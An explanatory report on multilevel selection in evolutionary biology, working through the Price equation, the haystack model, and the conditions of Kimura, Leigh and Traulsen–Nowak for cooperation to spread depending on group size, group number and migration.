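# Group number, group size and the conditions for cooperation under multilevel selection

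## Selection within groups and between groups

Multilevel selection is natural selection acting both among individuals within groups and among groups. Biologists use it chiefly to explain cooperation, which selection would seem to eliminate. A cooperator bears a cost c to provide a benefit b shared by other members of its group, while a defector does neither. Costs and benefits are measured in offspring, and the terms imply no motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, some of which call out when they see a predator, warning the others but exposing themselves. A monkey that keeps quiet still benefits from its neighbours' warnings, so it should leave more young than they do, and its silent descendants should eventually take over the group.

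The argument is sound for a single group. It fails for a population of many groups if those with more callers grow faster, because cooperators can then become a smaller share of every group but a larger share of the whole population. Biologists spent much of the twentieth century disputing how often this happens in nature.

### Two groups of ten

Suppose one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another has 2. Non-cooperators leave 1 + 0.5x offspring on average, where x is the share of cooperators in their group, and cooperators in the same group leave 0.1 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

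| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per defector | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Offspring of cooperators | 10.4 | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| All offspring | 13.2 | 10.8 | 24.0 |
| Cooperators' share afterwards | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Defectors do better than cooperators in both groups, but they do worse on average because eight of the ten defectors live in the slow-growing group, while eight of the ten cooperators live in the fast-growing one.

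Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson popularized a table of this kind in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. Gildenhuys (2003) reprints their numbers in *The Evolution of Altruism*. The share of altruists falls from 80% to 78.7% in one group of 100 and from 20% to 18.4% in the other, but rises from 50% to 51.6% in the whole population.

The result is fragile. If the groups start with 7 and 3 cooperators instead of 8 and 2, the overall share drops from 50% to 49.6%. It also drops if each group sends exactly ten offspring into the next generation, so that the faster-growing group contributes no more than the other. The overall share is then the plain average of 78.8% and 18.5%, which is 48.7%. *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* (2012) makes the same point about cells growing in different regions of a habitat, where the reversal cannot occur if all regions grow by about the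 same amount.

The gain lasts only if something keeps making the groups different from one another. If the two groups stay isolated, the share of cooperators keeps falling in each, so the overall share must eventually fall too. If the offspring of many such groups mix and form new groups of ten at random, the expected share of cooperators falls from 51.7% to 50.6% in one generation and below half in the next.

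### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published in 1970 an equation that separates the two opposing effects, and extended it in 1972. Its central quantity is covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For groups that start at equal size, the equation reads:

w̄ Δp = Cov(W, x) + E[Cov(w, z)]

On the left, w̄ is the average number of offspring in the whole population and Δp is the change in the cooperators' share. The first term on the right is the between-group part, the covariance between a group's average number of offspring, W, and its share of cooperators, x. The second is the within-group part, the covariance within each group between an individual's number of offspring, w, and its type, z (1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector), averaged over the groups. This version leaves out mutation and anything else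 that makes offspring differ from their parents.

In the example, the two groups lie 0.3 above and below the average share of cooperators, and 0.12 above and below the average of 1.2 offspring. The between-group part is 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. The within-group part is −0.1 × 0.16 = −0.016, where 0.1 is the cost and 0.16 is the variance of type inside each group (0.8 × 0.2). The sum is 0.020, and dividing it by 1.2 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

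The same steps work for any values of b and c when offspring numbers follow this pattern, a baseline plus b times the group's share of cooperators, minus c for each cooperator. A group made up wholly of cooperators then outproduces a group of defectors by b − c per head. Cooperators increase overall if

(b − c) × (variance between groups) > c × (variance within groups).

Cooperation increases when the group advantage, b − c, times the variance between groups exceeds the individual cost, c, times the variance within them. In the example, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so the condition is met, because 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 is greater than 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016.

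*Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) gives the condition in a shorter form that goes back to the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton's work of 1975. It uses F_ST, geneticists' measure of how distinct populations are, which is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. F_ST is 0 when all groups have the same make-up and 1 when every group is uniform and the groups differ. Cooperation can spread if F_ST > c/b. The two groups of ten have an F_ST of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, which is above the required 0.2. With 7 and 3 cooperators, F_ST is 0.16, which is below it.

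Hamilton is better known for the rule that an altruistic gene spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of giver and receiver. The resemblance is not a coincidence, because kin selection theory starts from the same overall covariance between trait and offspring, as Gardner (2020) shows in *Price's equation made clear*. It divides that covariance differently, into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its partners' traits. On Gardner's account, the long dispute between kin selection and group selection had little substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the slightly weaker claim that the two are equivalent in "most if not all cases".

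Researchers dispute how much the equation explains. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for every population but cannot predict what will happen in any of them. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no predictions and defends it as a general definition of selection. Both the criticism and the defence seem right, but the criticism matters more for the conditions for cooperation. The equation turns a given amount of variance into a change over one generation. The variance for the next generation has to come from a model of how groups form, mix, divide and die, and such models give very different results.

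Sober and Wilson likened their result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a data set reverses in the whole. Their example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women did worse than men overall but no worse within individual departments, because they tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) considers this a poor analogy because altruists make their groups productive, whereas the women did not make those departments selective. The distinction matters in studies of real populations. If a gene with no effect on output happens to be common among individuals on rich ground, a researcher relying on a naive covariance would attribute the soil's effect to the gene.

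Gildenhuys objects to the notion of group fitness because Sober and Wilson never use a value for it in their calculation. The Price equation does supply one, the average number of offspring per group member (1.32 and 1.08 in the groups of ten). Gildenhuys's objection that groups in the Sober and Wilson model have no offspring groups is harder to answer. These groups release individuals into a common pool and disappear, so a "fitter" group leaves behind more organisms but no groups of its own kind. The phrase "selection between groups" fits more literally in models where whole groups divide or replace one another.

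### Random groups

The least demanding way to form groups is to draw them at random from a large population. Let p be the share of cooperators in that population. A single random draw has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent draws has that variance divided by n. Random groups of size n therefore differ in their share of cooperators by a variance of only

p(1 − p)/n.

When half the population cooperates, this comes to 0.0625 for groups of four, 0.025 for groups of ten and 0.0025 for groups of a hundred. Almost all the remaining variation is within groups, where it works against cooperators. With the same b and c as before, random groups of ten give a between-group part of 0.010 and a within-group part of −0.0225, so cooperators decline. For groups of a hundred, the figures are 0.001 and about −0.025. Group size therefore matters even without a particular model of how groups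 compete.

The two groups of ten in the worked example differed in composition much more than randomly formed groups usually do. Randomly assigning ten cooperators and ten defectors to two groups of ten produces a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven about 2.3% of the time, and cooperators do not gain when the split is more even than that.

Since the total variance is p(1 − p), random grouping gives F_ST = 1/n, and the condition for cooperation becomes b/n > c. In the example, this holds for groups smaller than five. Everyone in the group shares the benefit in this set-up, including the cooperator who produced it, so b/n is also the part of the benefit that the cooperator gets back. At n = 4 a cooperator gives up 0.1 and gets back 0.125, a net gain. At n = 10 it gets back 0.05, a net loss. Wilson called the first case weak altruism and the second strong altruism, and random groups can support only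 the weak kind.

If the benefit goes only to others, random grouping does not help cooperators at any group size. Cooperators and defectors then have, on average, the same neighbours and receive the same benefits, so cooperators are worse off by c. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) credits this result to Hamilton, who concluded that this sort of cooperation requires some positive assortment, meaning that cooperators are grouped with other cooperators more often than they would be by chance.

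Assortment does not require individuals to recognise their own kind. It arises when relatives stay near each other or when very few individuals found each group. A group of a thousand descended from two random founders initially has the same proportion of each type as those founders, so the variance between such groups is p(1 − p)/2. By contrast, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) note in *The role of the ecological scaffold* that each round of pooling and random redistribution pushes the variance between groups back towards zero, apart from the small differences that the random draw creates.

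### Games and chance

Most models of group competition take their offspring numbers from a game. In the donation game each player either pays c to give its partner b, or does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator takes 3 and leaves its partner with −1. Game theorists label these payoffs with four letters:

- R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is b − c.
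- S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is −c.
- T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, is b.
- P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 0.

A game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both players prefer R to P. The donation game is the special case in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount against either kind of partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a Prisoner's Dilemma without this property. Its payoffs are R = 11, S = 0, T = 20 and P = 5, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 9 against a cooperator and by 5 against a defector. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish players 12.5. If players always meet their own type, altruists average 11 and selfish players 5.

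The threshold c/b applies to the additive case, in which each act of cooperation has a fixed cost and a fixed benefit. Beheim and Bell doubt that much of social life works this way. For example, the payoff from queuing depends on how many others queue. They show that in some such games, greater variance between groups can hinder a behaviour that would benefit the group.

These calculations give expected numbers, which are enough for a very large population. In a small one, the mix of types also changes by chance, which biologists call drift. They usually model it with the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random, so the population size N stays constant. If one cooperator of fitness 0.9 lives among nine defectors of fitness 1, the probability that it reproduces next is 0.9/9.9,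 or about 9%. Without new mutations, one type always takes over the whole population eventually. The probability that the descendants of one particular individual do so is its fixation probability.

If fitness does not vary, every individual has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all, and the fixation probability is 1/N. This neutral value is the yardstick for everything else: selection favours a new type if a single copy of it takes over with a probability above 1/N. For a mutant of constant fitness f among residents of fitness 1, the Moran process gives

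(1 − 1/f) / (1 − 1/f^N).

A single mutant with fitness 0.9 has a 5.9% chance of fixation in a population of ten, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. In a population of a hundred, its chance is about three in a million, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. The fitness disadvantage is the same in both, but random drift is much more likely to overcome it in the smaller population.

Jones and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated microbes that produce a public good and, as a result, take up nutrients 2% more slowly than their selfish rivals. They introduced a single altruist into a selfish population 100,000 times. With plentiful nutrients, the altruist took over in 4 runs, while a neutral mutant did so in about 600. With scarce nutrients, which held the selfish population to around 16 cells, the altruist took over in about 4,400 runs and the neutral mutant in about 5,800.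 Chance also allowed selfish mutants to invade altruistic populations, and even under scarcity a population was about twice as likely to turn selfish as to turn altruistic.

Formulas for fixation become complicated when fitness depends on who else is in the group, so theorists often assume weak selection, which means that payoffs change reproduction only slightly. Fitness might be 1 plus a hundredth of the payoff, so that the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 gives values between 0.99 and 1.03. A mutant with a constant fitness of 0.99 in a population of ten then has a 9.55% chance of taking over, slightly below the neutral 10%. Under weak selection the fixation probability is always 1/N plus a small correction, so theorists need only determine whether the correction is positive. For m groups of up to n individuals, one such calculation produced the 2006 rule b/c > 1 + n/m.

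## 1945 to 1983: early conditions on the size, number and isolation of groups

Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, proposed an early genetic model of group selection in a 1945 book review. He considered a mutation that helps a group but handicaps its carriers. Selection removes such a mutation from one large interbreeding population. But if the population is split into many small, isolated groups, selection is less efficient, and drift occasionally carries the mutation to fixation in one of them. That group then sends out more migrants than the others, and the migrants spread the mutation. The blog post *Wright (1945) on group selection* (2012) points out that later models, such as the table of two groups of ten, do not need drift.

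Wright's mechanism needs small groups. A mutant with fitness 0.9 has a 5.9% chance of taking over a population of ten, but only a 0.9% chance in a group of 25. The mechanism also needs enough isolation for a trait to take over a group by drift, and enough migration for the trait to spread to other groups. According to *Group Selection by Selective Emigration* (Rogers 1990), Wright apparently thought an intermediate amount of migration was best but never published a detailed analysis.

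Most biologists who wrote about the good of the group in those years had no such model. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* gives the example of a species that reproduces less in anticipation of future scarcity. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the most ambitious claim of this kind when he argued in a 1962 book that animals keep their numbers below what their food supply could support so as not to exhaust it. It was unclear how such restraint could evolve, because animals that showed none would gain in the same way as the vervets that keep quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Dawkins later called this problem "subversion from within".

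John Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he discussed Wynne-Edwards's book one evening in Oxford with David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. They agreed that Wynne-Edwards was interesting but wrong and that Hamilton's idea about relatives was different and right, and the term "kin selection" came out of that evening. George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) did much to turn biologists against group selection. Williams argued that they should not appeal to the good of the group where selection among individuals is explanation enough. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012), another post on the same blog, calls the critique advocacy, and it did mainly offer general reasons for doubt rather than thresholds. By then Maynard Smith had put the question in a form that others could use in calculations.

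### The haystack model

In *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, Maynard Smith (1964) imagined mice that live in haystacks. The life cycle has four steps:

1. A single fertilized female colonizes each haystack. She and her mate supply four copies of the gene that makes mice either docile or aggressive.
2. Her descendants breed inside the haystack for several generations. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones but slow the growth of the group.
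3. If even one of the four founding copies was aggressive, the docile gene has vanished from the haystack by the end of the season. An all-docile haystack stays docile and produces more mice.
4. The mice leave, mate across the whole population, and the females found new haystacks.

The arithmetic is short. Every haystack ends the season with only one kind of gene, so each mouse that leaves carries two copies of the same kind. Let p be the share of docile mice among them, and suppose an all-docile haystack produces K mice for every one that another haystack produces. With random mating, both founders are docile with probability p², so the docile share after the next season is

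Kp² / (1 + (K − 1)p²).

This exceeds p only if p > 1/(K − 1). If docile haystacks are three times as productive, a docility frequency of 60% rises to 63% in one season, but a frequency of 40% falls to 36%. If they are only twice as productive, docility cannot spread from any starting frequency. In *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, Taylor and Wilson (1988) describe the result as requiring a two-fold advantage and a gene that is already common. A rare docile gene can spread only if enough females mate inside their own haystack before leaving. If docile haystacks are 25% more productive, more than 80% of females must do so.

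*Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* reads Maynard Smith's haystack model as an attempt to give group selection its best chance. Maynard Smith thought group selection needed groups that were isolated for a time and started from very few founders. He also thought a group that ran out of food must not be able to move at once onto the supply of neighbours that had shown restraint. The haystacks meet all of these conditions. David Sloan Wilson, in Prosocial World's *truth and reconciliation for group selection 9*, calls the takeover of every mixed haystack "especially biased" because it makes selection within groups as strong as possible. Both descriptions are fair, since the way groups are founded favours docility and the takeover rule works against it.

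Wilson relaxed that rule in simulations published in 1987. In his illustration, a haystack founded with one altruistic gene in four might be only 8% altruistic after ten generations and still produce 40% more mice than a wholly selfish one. With the rule relaxed, altruism could evolve at reasonable values of b and c, even when it started out rare. Taylor and Wilson checked this with Hamilton's rule, written as b/c > 1/R, where R is the relatedness of group members. They considered altruism only in the last generation before dispersal, so b and c measure changes in the chance of founding a new group. For broods of five that breed once more before leaving, b/c must exceed about 1.8. If half the females mate before they leave, the threshold is about 1.4.

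Longer isolation lowers it further, because drift makes the members of a group more alike. These are Taylor and Wilson's values of R for groups of constant size with no mating before dispersal, with the threshold 1/R beside them:

| Generations in the group | R, groups of 20 | b/c must exceed | R, groups of 50 | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 1.72 |
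| 20 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

In the lower rows, altruism evolves under easily met conditions, but these rows hold only if b and c are extremely small. Longer isolation gives drift more time to make groups uniform, but it also gives defectors more time to take over. When c is large and isolation lasts many generations, defectors take over before drift can make the groups uniform, as Maynard Smith assumed. Isolation has little effect in groups that keep growing, because drift weakens as they grow. With broods of ten and exponential growth, R stays near 0.54 however long the mice remain isolated.

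Wilson's version still has a weakness, because a few purely altruistic groups can drive the result, and in nature a mutation or a migrant would soon introduce selfish individuals into such groups. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, therefore added a low, constant rate of mutation to a similar model. Altruism could still survive, depending on group size, the ratio of b to c and the number of generations in isolation.

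### Small groups and few migrants

In the haystack model, all the mice leave their groups at the same time, whereas Wynne-Edwards and many of his readers had in mind groups that stay in place for many generations, exchange a few migrants and sometimes die out. In models of such groups, an altruistic gene first has to take over a group by drift, as Wright had proposed. Altruistic groups then survive longer and recolonize the sites of groups that have gone extinct.

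Bruce Levin and William Kilmer simulated this process on a computer in 1974. They followed individual groups through selection, drift, migration, extinction and recolonization, and varied group size and the migration rate. The altruistic gene persisted only when groups were small, usually with fewer than 25 breeding members, and when migrants made up no more than about 5% of a group per generation. Wilson (1976), in *A Theory of Group Selection*, counted this among the models that made the process plausible, and added high extinction rates to the requirements. The consensus at the time was that natural populations seldom met all these conditions.

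James Crow and Kenichi Aoki took a different route in 1982. In their differential proliferation model, groups with more altruists multiply faster and displace the others, and the trait depends on many genes instead of one. Their condition has the same form as several others of the period, as Rogers notes. Altruism increases if

(group advantage) / (individual cost) > (variance within groups) / (variance between groups).

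The Price equation gave the same inequality for the two groups of ten, with b − c as the group advantage, but that example included no way to predict the variances. Wright had already found one for groups that receive a fraction d of their members each generation from the population at large. If drift and migration balance, and each of the n members carries two copies of every gene, the ratio on the right of the inequality is about 4nd when d is small.

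The product nd is the number of migrants a group receives per generation. With one migrant per generation, F_ST is 0.2 and the group advantage must exceed four times the individual cost. With five, it must exceed twenty times the cost. With one migrant every ten generations, an advantage of less than half the cost is enough. A low migration rate therefore does not keep the required advantage low in a large group, because 1% of a thousand is ten migrants per generation.

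Motoo Kimura, best known for the neutral theory of molecular evolution, derived the balance in 1983 from an equation for the whole population of groups. He assumed infinitely many groups and tracked φ(x), the distribution of groups according to their share x of the altruistic gene:

∂φ/∂t = ½ ∂²(Vφ)/∂x² − ∂(Uφ)/∂x + a(x − x̄)φ.

The first term on the right describes drift, with V = x(1 − x)/2n, so x spreads out faster among small groups. In the second term, U is the average change in x inside a group through mutation, migration and selection against altruists. The last term describes competition between groups. Groups with more than the average share x̄ of the altruistic gene become more numerous, and the rest become rarer. Shimakura later proved that the equation has solutions in *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for a diffusion model of intergroup selection* (1985). From 2014 on, mathematicians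 developed related equations for groups so large that drift inside them disappears.

Kimura found that the sign of one index predicts fairly well which level of selection wins:

D = a/d − 4ns.

Here a is the advantage per generation of a wholly altruistic group over a wholly selfish one, d is the share of each group that migrants replace per generation, n is group size and s is the individual disadvantage of the altruistic gene. (Kimura wrote c for a and m for d, but elsewhere in this report c is the cost and m is the number of groups.) The altruistic gene predominates if D is positive and stays rare if D is negative.

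For groups of 25 with 5% migration and an individual cost of 1%, 4ns is 1 and a must exceed 0.05. For groups of 250 with the same migration rate and cost, a must exceed 0.5. Even the lower threshold is hard to reach if groups compete only by dying out. If selfish groups last 20 generations on average, they die at a rate of 5% per generation, so an altruistic group that never died would have an advantage of only 0.05.

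In the index, doubling group size has the same effect on the balance as doubling migration. This equivalence may be particular to the kind of trait Kimura studied. *A scaling law of multilevel evolution* (Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko, 2021) examined groups that exchange no migrants, where mutation supplies new defectors. For an all-or-nothing trait under very weak selection, halving group size offset a doubling of the mutation rate, just as it offsets a doubling of migration in Kimura's index. For a trait that varies by degrees, the mutation rate hardly affected the balance when selection was very weak, but group size still did.

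### Leigh's condition

With infinitely many groups, Kimura could ignore chance in the fate of the groups themselves. Egbert Leigh, a biologist at the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute, put a finite number of them into the calculation in the same year. Leigh concluded that selection between groups has a reasonable chance of overriding selection within them only if

- groups exchange no migrants,
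- the founders of each group all come from a single parent group, and
- groups outnumber the reproducing individuals in each group (m > n).

The comparison of m with n arises because drift acts on groups as well as on individuals. Chance alone eventually leaves all the members of a group descended from one ancestor, and this takes longer in a larger group. Chance extinctions and replacements likewise eventually leave all groups descended from one ancestral group, and this takes longer when there are more groups. Differences between groups have to last a long time for selection among groups to act on them, because a group reproduces only once while its members go through many generations. If there are few groups, chance will usually erase the differences before this selection has had much effect.

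The rule about parent groups keeps those differences heritable. If a new group draws its founders equally from two unrelated groups, its composition is the average of theirs, and the variance between groups formed this way is half that between the parent groups. With ten parent groups, only a tenth of the variance remains, and an exceptionally cooperative group would have no offspring groups as cooperative as itself.

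Migration hinders group selection the most. Even one successful migrant per group lifetime (z = 1) considerably raises the strength of group selection required. Leigh's ban on migrants is much stricter than Levin and Kilmer's 5%. In a group of 25, 5% is more than one migrant per generation, or about 25 over a group lifetime of 20 generations. The two results are not fully comparable, because a simulation can include whatever extinction rate makes altruism survive, whereas Leigh asked when group selection has a reasonable chance without such extreme assumptions.

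Very few animals live this way. Herds, troops and colonies usually take in outsiders, and a small group that never did would become inbred. Wright had warned in 1932 that too much inbreeding leads to extinction. Leigh thought that only certain parasites qualify. The parasites in each infected host form a group. An infection can start from a single other host and receive no later arrivals, and there may be far more infected hosts than breeding parasites in any one of them. Group selection can also act against parasites that exploit their host too quickly, because they may kill it before they reach the next one. Parasites that regularly mix with other strains in the same host would not qualify.

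Later simulations have not widened the list much. *Simulation of group selection models* describes simulations of island, haystack and other models, with more detail and fewer simplifications than earlier work. Only eusocial insects (those with sterile workers), some parasites and a few other species met the conditions. Humans almost certainly did not, at least without the help of culture.

### What the defenders replied

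Defenders of group selection mostly accepted this mathematics but objected to its assumptions about groups. In 1989 Gregory Pollock complained that the critics had refuted a position Wynne-Edwards never held, since Wynne-Edwards described animals that lived in continuous populations and tended to stay near their birthplace. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* does not accept this as a defence. Maynard Smith had argued that restraint could survive cheats only if groups were isolated, whether or not Wynne-Edwards assumed they were, and Wynne-Edwards had offered no other protection against cheats.

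Wilson's reply, first published in 1975, was more constructive. Most plants and animals disperse during one short stage of life and spend the rest of it among a few neighbours. A caterpillar, for example, is confined to one or a few plants until it becomes a butterfly and crosses whole fields. Wilson called these temporary neighbourhoods trait-groups. Selection among trait-groups requires only that they differ in composition. It does not require isolation between generations, extinction or drift to fixation.

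Random differences between groups support only weak altruism, as the calculation for random groups showed, but clustering can support stronger altruism. Suppose five females settle at random on a plant and lay ten eggs each, with offspring of the same type as their mother. An altruistic larva then has, on average, nine more altruistic neighbours than a selfish larva has, so altruism can evolve if the fitness it loses is less than nine times the benefit it gives each of its 49 neighbours. If b is the total benefit to others and c is the altruist's loss, b/c must exceed 49/9, or about 5.4. Wilson conceded that the model explains no trait that kin selection could not also explain, but argued that it enlarges the range of situations in which such traits evolve. This is a large concession, though it also removes the need for Leigh's sealed groups.

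Rogers disputed the belief that migration always hinders the evolution of altruism. Migration makes groups more alike, but it is also the only way productive groups can benefit if their advantage lies in sending out emigrants, and the two effects largely cancel. In Rogers's model with 100 groups, raising immigration from 20% to 80% per generation eased the conditions for altruism by about a quarter. Group size remained an obstacle. For groups of 50 with 80% immigration, the proportional gain in emigrants from a wholly altruistic group had to be about 125 times the individual cost. Michael Gilpin and Barbara Taylor confirmed the results of an earlier version of the model but still doubted that the process matters much in evolution.

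Michael Wade, who had already selected whole populations of flour beetles in the laboratory, thought the debate had focused on too narrow a case. In *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, Wade (1985) extended Price's division of selection to groups that exchange migrants, and noted that the between-group and within-group parts need not have opposite signs. Breeders of livestock and crops often select the best families and the best individuals within them, and make faster progress than with either method alone. A trait that benefits both its bearer and the group needs neither small groups nor isolation to spread. Leigh's condition applies to traits that benefit the group but harm the individual, and Wade's algebra does not relax the requirements for those traits.

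## 2006: the condition linking benefit, cost, group size and number of groups

Leigh's comparison of m with n indicates when group selection has a reasonable chance, but not how large b must be relative to c. In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak derived that condition from a model simple enough to solve by hand. If there are many groups, selection favours cooperation when b/c > 1 + n/m. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) presented this condition alongside Hamilton's rule and similar rules for reciprocity and social networks.

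### One birth at a time

The population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Everyone plays the donation game with all other members of the group, and an individual's average payoff determines its fitness. The model then repeats the following steps:

1. One individual from the whole population reproduces. Fitter individuals are more likely to be the one.
2. The offspring has the same type as its parent and joins the parent's group.
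3. If the group still has n members or fewer, nothing else happens.
4. If the group now has n + 1 members, a random member usually dies. With a small probability q, the group splits instead. Its members scatter at random into two new groups, and one group, picked at random, dies, so that the number of groups stays at m.

In this model, a cooperative group does better only because its members reproduce faster, so it overfills more often and gets more chances to split. Groups never fight each other. Suppose again that b = 3, c = 1 and fitness is 1 plus a hundredth of the payoff. Members then have a fitness of 1.02 in an all-cooperator group and 1 in an all-defector group, so the cooperative group splits 2% more often.

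Cooperative groups are as likely to die as any others. Nowak calls this "group fecundity selection", as opposed to "group viability selection", in which cooperative groups die less often. Groups in this model divide into new groups, so it avoids Gildenhuys's complaint that the groups in Sober and Wilson's model have no offspring groups.

The calculation works only if splitting is rare. In a group of ten, a neutral mutant that takes over does so in 90 births on average. At q = 0.001, a full group has about 1,000 births between splits, so one type has nearly always taken over by the time the group splits, and both new groups contain only that type. Takeover time grows roughly with the square of group size. In a group of a hundred it is 9,900 births, so splitting at q = 0.001 would no longer be rare enough.

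### From one cooperator to the whole population

For a single cooperator's descendants to replace all the defectors, they must first take over their group, and that group must then take over the population. The probability that both happen is the product of the two fixation probabilities.

To take over the group, cooperators must go from 1 to n, which takes n − 1 steps. At each step a cooperator's payoff is lower than a defector's by c + b/(n − 1). It pays c, and it receives help from one cooperator fewer than the defectors do, because it does not help itself. Over n − 1 steps the disadvantage adds up to (n − 1)c + b. Under weak selection this gives

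chance of taking over the group = (1/n) × [1 − (ω/2) × ((n − 1)c + b)],

where ω is the intensity of selection, 0.01 in the example.

To take over the population, cooperative groups must go from 1 to m, which takes m − 1 steps. At each step a cooperative group has an advantage of b − c over a group of defectors, so that

chance of then taking over the population = (1/m) × [1 + (ω/2) × (m − 1)(b − c)].

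If selection did nothing (ω = 0), the product would be 1/(nm), the chance of a neutral mutant. The product exceeds this value if the gain between groups is greater than the loss within them:

(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

The right-hand side is the same as nc + (b − c). Subtracting b − c from both sides leaves (m − 2)(b − c) > nc, or

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

If there are many groups, the 2 hardly matters and the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m.

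With ten groups of ten, b = 3 and c = 1, a single cooperator has a 9.41% chance of taking over its group, slightly below the neutral 10%. Its group then has a 10.91% chance of taking over the population, slightly above the neutral 10%. Multiplying the two gives the cooperator a 1.03% chance of taking over the population, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. With five groups, a group of cooperators has a 20.8% chance of taking over the population, above the neutral 20%, but the cooperator's overall chance is 1.96%, just below the neutral 2%.

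Group size n and the number of groups m have opposite effects because each additional group member adds a step that costs cooperators c, while each additional group adds a step that gains them b − c. Leigh's requirement of more groups than members per group corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2, since 1 + n/m is 2 when the two numbers are equal.

In the supplement to his article, Nowak derives the short formula in another way. He treats competition between groups as a second game, in which a cooperative group always gets b − c and a group of defectors always gets 0. He then multiplies the payoffs within groups by n and those between groups by m, and adds them. Against a defector, a cooperator now gets bm − c(m + n) and another defector gets 0, so cooperating is better if b/c > 1 + n/m. The same condition makes cooperating better against a cooperator. The combined game has the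 same structure as a game between relatives with a relatedness of m/(m + n), which is ½ for ten groups of ten. In 2007, biologists derived the condition from kin selection.

### What counts as the benefit

In these formulas, b is the total benefit of a cooperator's help, shared by the other n − 1 members of the group. Payoffs are averaged over all partners, so a cooperator incurs c once and each of the others gets b/(n − 1). Nowak's supplement, which has a cooperator pay c so that every other group member gets b, is easy to misread. The ratio b/c is correct if cost and benefit are both totals or both amounts per recipient. Dividing the benefit to one recipient by the total cost makes the ratio too small by a factor of n − 1.

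If a vervet's alarm call costs the caller 1 and gives each of nine neighbours a benefit of 0.3, the total benefit is 2.7. With ten groups of ten, the required ratio of benefit to cost is 2.25, so selection favours calling even though no single neighbour gains as much as the caller loses.

The effect of group size also depends on whether the benefit must be divided. If it must, as with food, a larger group raises the required benefit-to-cost ratio without changing the total benefit, b. But an alarm call may be worth as much to each of ninety-nine neighbours as to each of nine, in which case b grows with the group. With ten groups, a call that costs 1 must be worth at least 0.25 to each neighbour in groups of ten, but only about 0.14 in groups of a hundred, so larger groups make the condition slightly easier to meet for this kind of benefit.

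### When there are only a few groups

Using m instead of m − 2 makes a negligible difference to the threshold when there are a hundred groups, but a very large one when there are three. The thresholds below are for groups of ten with rare splitting and no migration.

| Number of groups (m) | b/c must exceed 1 + n/(m − 2) | Short formula, 1 + n/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no ratio is enough | 6.00 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 4.33 |
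| 4 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The short formula always sets the threshold too low, because it gives the value for a population with two more groups. For an act with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, it implies that selection favours cooperation with as few as three groups, when at least five are needed. This mistake is easy to make because the main text of Nowak's article gives only the short formula and lists weak selection and rare splitting as its conditions. The requirement that there be many groups is in the supplement.

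Two groups are never enough for cooperation to be favored, however large the benefit. With two groups there is only one step between groups, and it gains the cooperators b − c. The loss within the group is nc + (b − c). Increasing b raises the gain and the loss equally, so the loss always exceeds the gain by nc. At b = 100 and c = 1 in groups of ten, the gain is 99 and the loss is 109. The within-group loss includes b because a cooperator helps the defectors it must displace before its group can benefit from being cooperative.

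### Migrants

Traulsen and Nowak also let some offspring move to another, randomly chosen group. A defector that arrives among cooperators is more likely to take over than a cooperator that arrives among defectors, so migration helps defectors. Let z be how many individuals migrate, on average, during one group's lifetime (Nowak writes μ). If groups are large and there are many of them, selection favours cooperation when

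b/c > 1 + z + n/m.

One migrant per group lifetime raises the required ratio by 1, which is as much as adding m members to every group.

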